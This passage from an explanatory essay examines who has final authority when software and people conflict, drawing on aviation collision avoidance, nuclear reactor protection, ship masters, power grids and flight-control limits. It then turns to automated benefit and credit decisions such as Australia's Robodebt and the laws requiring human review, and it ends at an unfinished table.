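Waymo could decide for itself how often its cars ask a person for help. Airlines and nuclear plants have less freedom because regulators have already decided, often after a fatal accident, whether the person or the software prevails in many conflicts. The rules vary even within one industry. Airline pilots must normally obey the automatic collision-avoidance system within seconds, even against a controller's orders, but the law also lets them break flight rules in an emergency.

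### How two aircraft avoid each other

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control and acts as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. According to a 2011 FAA booklet, TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. When little time is left, a voice says "traffic" so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

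The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. When the collision-avoidance system on one aircraft selects "climb", it sends a message that restricts the other aircraft's system to downward advisories. Occasionally both systems pick the same direction at the same instant. Each transponder has a unique address, and the system on the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it works because both systems follow it.

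TCAS assumes that a pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. According to the FAA's safety studies, it reduces near-collisions by more than 90%, although it also causes a few. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a late arrival at another airport, while his colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigators at the BFU, describes how maintenance had removed the visual conflict alarm from his radar screen and cut the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe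 noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as he finished speaking, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The aircraft were then 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which left them about 35 seconds.

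The Boeing's captain began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. The Tupolev's captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the advisories, repeated his instruction to descend, and the Tupolev continued down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

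The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions alone would also have been enough.

| The Tupolev | The Boeing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the controller and descends | Receives no advisory and stays level | They miss |
| Follows the system and climbs | Follows the system and descends | They miss |
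| Follows the controller and descends | Follows the system and descends | They collide |

To choose safely, the Tupolev's crew needed to know what the Boeing's crew would do. The advisory to climb was good evidence of that, because the Boeing had very probably received an advisory to descend. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but argued that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Experience would not have helped much, since neither crew had another way to learn the other's intentions in time.

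The Tupolev crew's choice was still understandable. Their operating manual described following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The equipment's manufacturer described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in a conflict.

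Better guidance existed, but it was obscure. ICAO (2002), a letter sent to governments after the collision, quotes training objectives from 1997 that told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. These objectives were in an attachment to an earlier letter, and BFU found that they conflicted with ICAO's main documents. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) also notes that the same conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months before the collision. Two wide-bodied airliners nearly collided after a crew manoeuvred against an advisory, and people on board were injured.

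Since 2003, ICAO procedures have required pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground take precedence over it. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller must not try to change an aircraft's path after its pilot reports an advisory. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew has returned, or is returning, to its cleared path.

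These rules remove the second source of instructions only if the controller knows about the advisory. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, but the controller missed the report, partly because another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it can reverse an advisory in more cases where two aircraft climb or descend together.

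Pilots keep a little discretion over collision-avoidance advisories. According to the FAA, a crew may decline an advisory if it has definitely seen the aircraft that triggered it and can keep clear of that aircraft, but the crew is then responsible for doing so. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may be a different one, especially at night.

### Thirty minutes without the operator

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant level with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system inserts the control rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so other automatic functions start the emergency cooling. Under IEEE 603, a standard that US plants follow, a protective action must run to completion once it has begun, and staff must then take deliberate action to return the system to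 normal.

Designers protect against faulty sensors by using several measuring channels and acting when enough of them agree. Suppose each of four channels misses a real emergency one time in 100 and gives a false signal equally often. If the system shuts the reactor down whenever at least two channels signal an emergency, it misses one only when at least three channels fail, which happens about four times in a million. A needless shutdown requires at least two false signals, which happens about six times in 10,000. These figures assume that the channels fail independently, so designers also try to measure the same danger in different ways.

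KTA 3501, a German nuclear safety standard, also gave staff time to think by requiring designers to automate the protective actions that an accident might require in its first 30 minutes. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but the same idea appears in international guidance. According to Lackman and Söderlund, it is meant to stop operators from jumping to conclusions and intervening mistakenly, as they did within minutes at Three Mile Island. Operators must still be able to follow what the automatic systems are doing during that half hour.

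Some plants restrict what operators can do, as well as reducing what they need to do. At the Swedish plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, operators could not intervene in most safety functions. They could influence the valves that isolate the reactor only when sensor measurements met certain conditions. Lackman and Söderlund see this as part of a wider trend since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

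The 30-minute practice works only for failures that designers have foreseen. The Forsmark operators stepped in after 22 minutes, when automation should still have been enough. The plant may not have needed their help so soon, but a design that blocked manual action for the full half hour would have stopped them from restoring the control-room display then.

### Permission to break the rules

Some laws deliberately allow an expert to break other rules. The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who leaves the path a controller has assigned must tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, according to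 the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). The regulator can also ask for a written report afterwards.

These conditions limit the pilot's authority without delaying its use, because nobody has to approve the deviation beforehand and the pilot explains it later. The words "to the extent required" also rule out a general suspension of the rules. For example, a pilot with an engine fire may turn towards the nearest runway without permission, but the emergency doesn't excuse an unrelated violation on the same flight.

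Reactor staff gained a similar power later. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, proposed the change, it explained that its regulations did not allow departures from a reactor's licence conditions or technical specifications "under any circumstances". Technical specifications are binding operating limits, such as the minimum safety equipment that must be available. An emergency could therefore force staff to choose between obeying the licence and protecting the public.

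The final rule, published in 1983 and known as 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows reasonable action that departs from the licence in an emergency, if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no adequate action that complies with the licence is immediately apparent. The last condition concerns what staff can see at the time, so they do not break the rule merely because an investigator later finds a compliant alternative.

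Paragraph (y) of the same rule requires the action to be approved beforehand by at least a licensed senior operator, who holds the higher of the two main grades of control-room licence. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is a minimum, and that someone with greater authority could also decide. A newer set of rules for other reactor designs, also in the eCFR, keeps the emergency clause and also lets a new category of operator, the generally licensed reactor operator, approve the action.

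Because the minimum rank is this low, staff need not wait for head office. An accident in Japan, where different rules applied, shows why this is useful. On 12 March 2011, Masao Yoshida, manager of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was having seawater pumped into an overheating reactor when a senior company executive told him to stop. Yoshida announced over a video link that he would comply, but quietly told his staff to continue. Later studies found that much of the water had probably not reached the core, so his decision may have achieved less than people first thought. He could not have known this, and stopping would have removed one of his few remaining means of cooling.

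Like any right to override, the emergency clause is useless where staff have no working controls. It helps more with actions that designers left to people, such as running equipment beyond its permitted limits or connecting it in an unusual way.

### The ship's master and the ship without a crew

The captain, or master, of a merchant ship has a comparable power under chapter V of the SOLAS convention, the main international treaty on safety at sea. Neither the owner, the operating company nor anyone else may prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is "necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment". The clause deals mainly with commercial pressure. A company that wants its cargo delivered on time cannot lawfully order the master to sail through a storm the master considers too dangerous.

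Ship crews usually have more time to act than pilots. A master may watch a storm or another vessel approach for many minutes or hours, and can often see the danger directly. Collision rules at sea set out how ships should pass each other, but they too allow crews to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Broad authority also carries risks. In 2012 the captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* sailed too close to the island of Giglio in order to salute people ashore. The ship struck rocks, and 32 people died.

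An autonomous ship might have nobody on board to use this authority. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been drafting a code for such ships, with a voluntary version planned for May 2026 and a mandatory one planned to be in force from 2032. An IMO working group agreed in 2022 and 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

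These principles keep a responsible person in place, but a master ashore, like the water plant's operator in a distant control room, has to rely on sensor data. If the data link is lost, the master can lose both that data and control of the ship. Drafts of the code therefore also provide for a fallback state. Stopping, for instance, may be suitable in open water but dangerous in a busy channel.

### Cutting off customers to save the grid

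On power grids, both software and people can disconnect customers during a shortage. Automatic load shedding does this when the grid's frequency falls to set levels, before power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which would make the shortage worse. Control-room staff can order utilities to do it earlier. An early version of the North American reliability standards gave grid operators "clear decision-making authority to take whatever actions are needed" to keep their areas reliable.

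Texas came close to needing automatic power cuts as well as manual ones during the winter storm of February 2021, when cold weather shut down many power plants. Staff at ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered utilities to disconnect customers. The frequency still fell from its normal 60 hertz to about 59.30, just above the level at which the first automatic cuts would have started. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, more power plants could have disconnected, but the staff's orders brought the frequency back up in time.

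Those orders probably saved the grid, but millions of people lost heating, many of them for days. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them due to cold. Reconnecting customers could not undo that harm. Relays are also suited only to the problem they were designed for, as the automatic cuts in the Iberian blackout showed.

Grid operators may cut off too few customers because they fear being blamed. In August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The joint US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before a critical line failed could have prevented it. Staff did not act mainly because their alarm software had failed and they did not understand how serious the situation was. But the investigators also recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation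 when they cut power under approved guidelines. Without that protection, an operator might hesitate to black out some customers to prevent a larger blackout that might not happen.

### How hard can a pilot push?

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether software should limit a pilot's commands. Modern Airbus aircraft normally have hard limits. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, but the computers will not let the aircraft stall, bank beyond about 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

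Hard limits let a frightened pilot demand the strongest safe manoeuvre at once, without having to judge where the limit is. Soft limits let the pilot accept damage to the aircraft to avoid something worse. Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about five times the force of gravity, which bent the wings, and everyone survived. But a modern Airbus would probably have stopped the aircraft from rolling over, so the case doesn't clearly favour either design.

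The Hudson River landing also supports both sides. US investigators found that the Airbus's protections let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that the software also reduced the effect of his nose-up commands in the last seconds before the aircraft hit the water.

Hard limits depend on accurate data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief, false spikes in several measurements, including the angle of attack. The flight computers normally compared the three values and ignored a spike for 1.2 seconds, but they could not handle a second spike that arrived just as that period ended. They used the false value, which indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pushed the nose down.

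The captain had already disconnected the autopilot and was flying by hand, but this did not switch off the protection. He pulled back on the stick, and for almost two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It dropped 650 feet, then dropped again less violently a few minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. The crew diverted to a remote airfield and landed safely.

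A softer limit might have given the captain control slightly sooner, but people would probably still have hit the ceiling, since the harm began with the computers' first command. Better handling of the data therefore mattered more than a stronger right to override, and Airbus changed how the computers check angle of attack. The Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The 737 MAX software used one sensor at a time, but the Qantas case shows that having three does not help if the software combines their data badly.

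Removing automatic protection can also be dangerous. On Air France flight 447, the computers withdrew the hard limit against stalling after ice blocked the speed sensors. Airbus had designed the software to return authority to the pilots when its data became unreliable, but the pilots were most confused at that point. They held the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

Pilots have a general rule for such confusion, which Ong and colleagues describe as a duty to understand what the automation is doing at all times. If pilots lose that understanding, they reduce the automation step by step, or disconnect it, until they regain it. The Qantas captain could not follow this rule fully, because disconnecting the autopilot still left the flight computers between his stick and the aircraft.

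### A landing without the pilots

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, with pilots supervising. Ong and colleagues note that pilots may not use these systems outside their certified limits on crosswind and other conditions. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, sells a system for smaller aircraft that takes over when a pilot cannot continue. It chooses an airport by considering weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself.

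The first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure, and the system engaged automatically. According to the operator, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they chose to leave the system in control because of the weather and the complexity of the situation. The aircraft landed safely. The system had automatically radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, which led to mistaken early reports.

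Here the software had control, but the pilots kept the last word because they could disconnect it by pressing a button. This arrangement lets the software keep flying if the pilots are unconscious and lets them take over if they are capable. It would still fail if a pilot short of oxygen felt well enough to take over but was too impaired to fly, which is a known effect of losing cabin pressure. One successful landing is too little evidence to estimate how reliable the system is.

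### What decides the last word

Four factors explain much of the pattern in these arrangements, although regulators did not derive the arrangements from a single theory. The table compares the factors. In it, a "needless action" is one that the software or person takes by mistake.

| Situation | Time to act | Must others' actions match? | Quality of measurements | Result of a needless action | Last word |
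|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft about to collide | Seconds | Yes | Usually good | A few hundred feet of altitude change | Software, with narrow exceptions |
| Reactor near a safety limit | Seconds | No | Several channels that vote | Lost electricity | Software |
| Reactor emergency outside the licence | Minutes or hours | Sometimes | May be failing | Could worsen the accident | Senior operator |
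| Ship in danger | Usually minutes or hours | Sometimes | Crew can often check directly | Delay or damage, sometimes worse | Master |
| Grid short of power | Seconds to hours | Yes | Frequency is easy to measure | Customers lose power | Relays in seconds, staff before then |
| Aircraft near a flight limit | Seconds or less | No | Can fail in confusing ways | Can injure people on board | Depends on the manufacturer |

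Lack of time is a strong reason to let software act first, but a weaker reason to give it the final decision. A reactor can shut down automatically, and its staff can restart it once they know why it shut down. The water plant's turbidity rule is similar. But injuries from a sudden dive cannot be undone, so the short time available to the Qantas captain made a false command harder to correct.

The result of a needless action therefore matters as much as speed. If a mistaken shutdown only costs money, designers can set the limits cautiously and accept some false alarms. A needless power cut to a city in winter can kill people, which is one reason to let staff choose when and where to cut power if they have time.

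The need to coordinate can justify obeying software even when the person is more skilled. A pilot might judge an approaching aircraft better than TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, but would still need to know what the other crew was about to do. This reason is weaker when people have time to talk, as officers on two ships often do by radio.

The quality of the measurements also affects who should decide, but bad data can mislead the person as well as the software. The water plant's operator could look at the water, but the Air France pilots, at night and in cloud, had no outside view to check their instruments against.

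Airbus and Boeing set limits on pilots differently, even though they build aircraft for the same airlines, under similar safety rules, and their pilots have equally little time to react. Their choices depend partly on whether they expect more harm from pilots who exceed a limit by mistake or from limits that stop pilots who have good reason to exceed them. Accidents of either kind are too rare to show which harm is greater.

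## What does the law require when an automated rule decides about a person?

Pilots and reactor staff may have only seconds to overrule software, but a benefit office usually has weeks, and the person affected can explain her circumstances. Courts considered how far officials may rely on fixed rules long before software could apply them.

### Officials must not "shut their ears"

Parliament often gives officials discretion, which is a legal power to choose. Under British law, officials may adopt a policy for using this power, but may not follow the policy so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. Lawyers call this mistake fettering discretion.

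The leading case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970, reported 1971). A 1966 Act let the Board of Trade pay grants towards new industrial equipment, usually 20% of the cost. The Board made a rule not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost only about £20. A 20% grant on these roughly 200,000 cylinders would have been worth about £800,000. Such a limit presumably spares officials from handling small claims, but British Oxygen's claim as a whole was large.

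The company still lost on this point. Lord Reid, one of the judges, expected a large authority with many similar applications to develop a policy so precise that it "could well be called a rule". He did not object to this, as long as the authority was always willing "to listen to anyone with something new to say". It did not have to hold an oral hearing. Officials had carefully considered everything the company told them, so they were free to refuse.

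On this reasoning, an office could automate a strict rule if somebody reads what applicants write and has the power to act on it. An office comes close to refusing to listen if its program accepts only the facts the form asks for and nobody considers anything else.

The doctrine against fettering discretion applies only where an official has a choice. If a statute fixes a payment by formula, the official has no discretion to fetter, and the question is whether the software applies the formula correctly. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the formula incorrectly.

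### How Robodebt calculated debts

Between 2015 and 2019, a programme popularly known as Robodebt recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the programme.

By law, a person's benefit depended on her actual income in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a year. Software compared this total with the income she had declared, and if the two differed, she was told to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. It then treated her as overpaid in every fortnight where the average exceeded what she could earn without losing benefit.

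Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year, which the software averaged to A$500 in each of 26 fortnights. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit. She would owe nothing, but the software would put her debt at A$2,275 and could add a 10% penalty.

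These figures are invented, but the pattern was common. An expert who reported to the commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year start and end at different times.

### The check that disappeared

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give more specific pay information.

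Robodebt removed this investigation in most cases. It covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years alone, and by late 2016 the software was sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

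The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40% of recipients made contact in trials in 2015. By 27 January 2017 the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme.

The old system protected people because officers had a duty to find out what each recipient had actually earned. Having a person operate the scheme would not have been enough. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff relied on the same tax data whenever a recipient failed to reply.

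Reviews of individual cases did not fix the rule either. Tribunal members set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department obtained other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier to do because they were not published.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the legislation, but the scheme continued until November 2019. Two months before it ended, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected averaging as proof of a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package made up mostly of this measure. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a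 political party, the commission estimated that the scheme cost the government A$565 million overall.

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access to the underlying rules for independent experts. Holmes also asked the government to consider a body that could audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

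An official review of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. In November 2025 the government made a new tool compulsory for deciding how much support older people receive at home. Assessors collect the information but cannot override the tool's classification. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the department has received 834 requests for internal review. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of decisions and the results of the reviews. The Senate has passed a bill that would make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported.

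### Which laws cover a simple rule?

The Australian government at first hoped to use artificial intelligence for Robodebt. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that Data61, part of the national science agency, advised that the data might not be good enough, so the government used fixed rules. A law that covers only AI may therefore not apply to a scheme like Robodebt. The table compares five sets of provisions on this point.

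| Provision | Who has to comply | Does it cover rules written by people? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes | The affected person can ask for a human to intervene |
| EU's AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Generally no | An overseer can disregard, override or stop the system |
| UK's 2025 Act | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes | The affected person can ask for a human to intervene |
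| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Yes | A person makes the final decision if the impact is high |
| US Medicare Advantage rules | Private insurers that run Medicare plans | Yes | A health professional reviews denials on medical grounds |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whatever the type of software, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two situations, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

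The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because one company can calculate a score and another can make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score of how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

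Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

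A program such as Robodebt, like the turbidity rule, would probably fall outside the Act, but the GDPR would cover it. The Act's oversight duties have not yet begun. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

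### A looser rule in the UK and a broader one in Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, with an exception for sensitive information such as health data, according to the law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result and ask for human review. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reports.

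Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, points out that under UK data protection law, human review helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something an organisation may have to provide. An employer who gives a person a real part in every decision no longer has to follow the special rules on automated decisions, so a rejected applicant loses the rights that come with those rules. Employers therefore have an incentive to involve a person, and could try to get the same result by having someone just click "approve".

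The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. According to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), the ICO expects a reviewer to have the authority, information and capacity to change the outcome before it takes effect. A manager who sees only the candidates that software has shortlisted usually cannot reconsider those it rejected.

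In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took the same view, concluding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants the government to put this into regulations and to give people enough information to challenge a decision effectively (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). The ICO had told the committee that it did not consider the challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

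Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, avoids the problem of defining "solely" by covering systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems built on written rules. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide by itself at the two lower levels, where effects are usually brief and reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive binds only federal departments, so it does not protect people from automated decisions by banks or employers.

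### Health insurance in the United States

US health insurers use software to predict how much care a patient will need, and patients have sued insurers for cutting off care based on those predictions. Since 2024, federal rules have required private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a version of the public insurance scheme for older people, to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history and her doctor's recommendations. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but cannot end her cover on that prediction alone. Before an insurer denies care on medical grounds, a doctor or another suitable health professional must review the decision.

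These rules address Meehl's broken-leg problem because the reviewer has to consider facts that a prediction from other patients' records may miss. A California law that took effect in January 2025 applies a similar rule to many other health plans. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer cannot avoid it by using a simple program.

A duty to involve a doctor can still become a formality. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If that figure is right, no reviewer could have read a patient's file in the time. Cigna disputed the account and defended the process as a way to pay doctors faster.

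### Why critics distrust oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argued that they often rely on people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues, for example, made worse predictions when they overruled the program. Green also argued that because an official reviewer reassures the public, an agency may find it easier to introduce a flawed algorithm that it should not use at all.

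Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its overseers can do the job. Few agencies could meet this standard today, but a benefit office could meet part of it by checking a sample of its decisions against payslips.

The evidence behind this criticism mostly concerns reviewers who try to improve a prediction. A Robodebt officer had a different task, which was to find out what someone had earned, and a few payslips would show that. Reviewers probably do much better when they can obtain a decisive fact than when they must judge the same information again. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick also summarises, add that people serve different purposes in automated systems, such as correcting errors, justifying a decision, being accountable for it or slowing it down. A law that only requires a human doesn't specify which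 of these the person should do, so it is unclear how anyone would know whether she has done it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about what happens to the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" who, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". This protects the organisation and the technology by shifting responsibility to someone who had little control.

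People often discuss the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in these terms. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the car's software was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, so the case is not a pure example of Elish's idea. But people are known to be bad at watching for a rare failure for hours, and Uber chose to rely on a driver doing so.

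Under Robodebt, most of the harm fell on recipients rather than caseworkers. The department made recipients responsible for finding errors in a calculation that nobody had explained to them.

### Is a hearing worth having if it changes nothing?

Green's argument is about whether people make decisions more accurate. Even if they don't, someone who loses a benefit may have a right to speak to a person and hear the reasons. American courts have disagreed about how important this is.

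In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court decided that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Recipients had to be allowed to speak in person, partly because many could not write well enough to make their case on paper. The same year, Lord Reid thought written applications were enough, but the applicant in his case was a large company.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits without first holding a hearing. It weighed the person's interest and how much a hearing would reduce the risk of error against the cost to the government. Under this test, a hearing is much harder to justify if software already makes few mistakes. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the court had ignored the harm to people's dignity when officials decide about them without hearing them.

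Some experimental evidence supports the idea that being heard matters in itself. In a 1990 study by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process was fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

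This result also shows a danger that an office could hold hearings that never change anything, and people might still feel better about the decision. Feeling heard is therefore a poor test of whether an office listens. Lord Reid's condition is stricter because it requires an authority to be willing to act on something new.

Giving reasons is easier to defend because people can use them. A Robodebt recipient told that the department had spread her summer wages across the year would have seen the mistake at once. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so she would have had to work it out herself before she could challenge it.

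Software could give such an explanation and take a statement at any hour, and some people might prefer to tell a machine about their debts or illness. Whether giving a statement to software counts as a hearing depends on why hearings matter. If they matter because they bring out new facts, software that interprets those facts correctly and can change the result might do as well as an official. But software cannot replace the official if hearings matter because someone should answer to the person affected, since it cannot be held responsible for its decision.

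Hearings also cost money, although less than one would expect from the number of automated decisions. If one in five of the people who received Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters had asked for a half-hour conversation, the calls would have taken 2,000 hours a week, or about 67 staff at 30 hours each. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff anyway to deal with enquiries.

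## How should authority be divided in a new system?

Regulators and courts have decided who has final authority in many cockpits, reactors and benefit offices. A company building a new system often has to decide this without a binding rule. Engineers have wanted a general method for doing so since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of American air traffic control.

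### Fitts's list

Fitts and his nine co-authors compared people with the machines of their day. The table shortens their 11 statements, which appear in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| What people did better | What machines did better |
|---|---|
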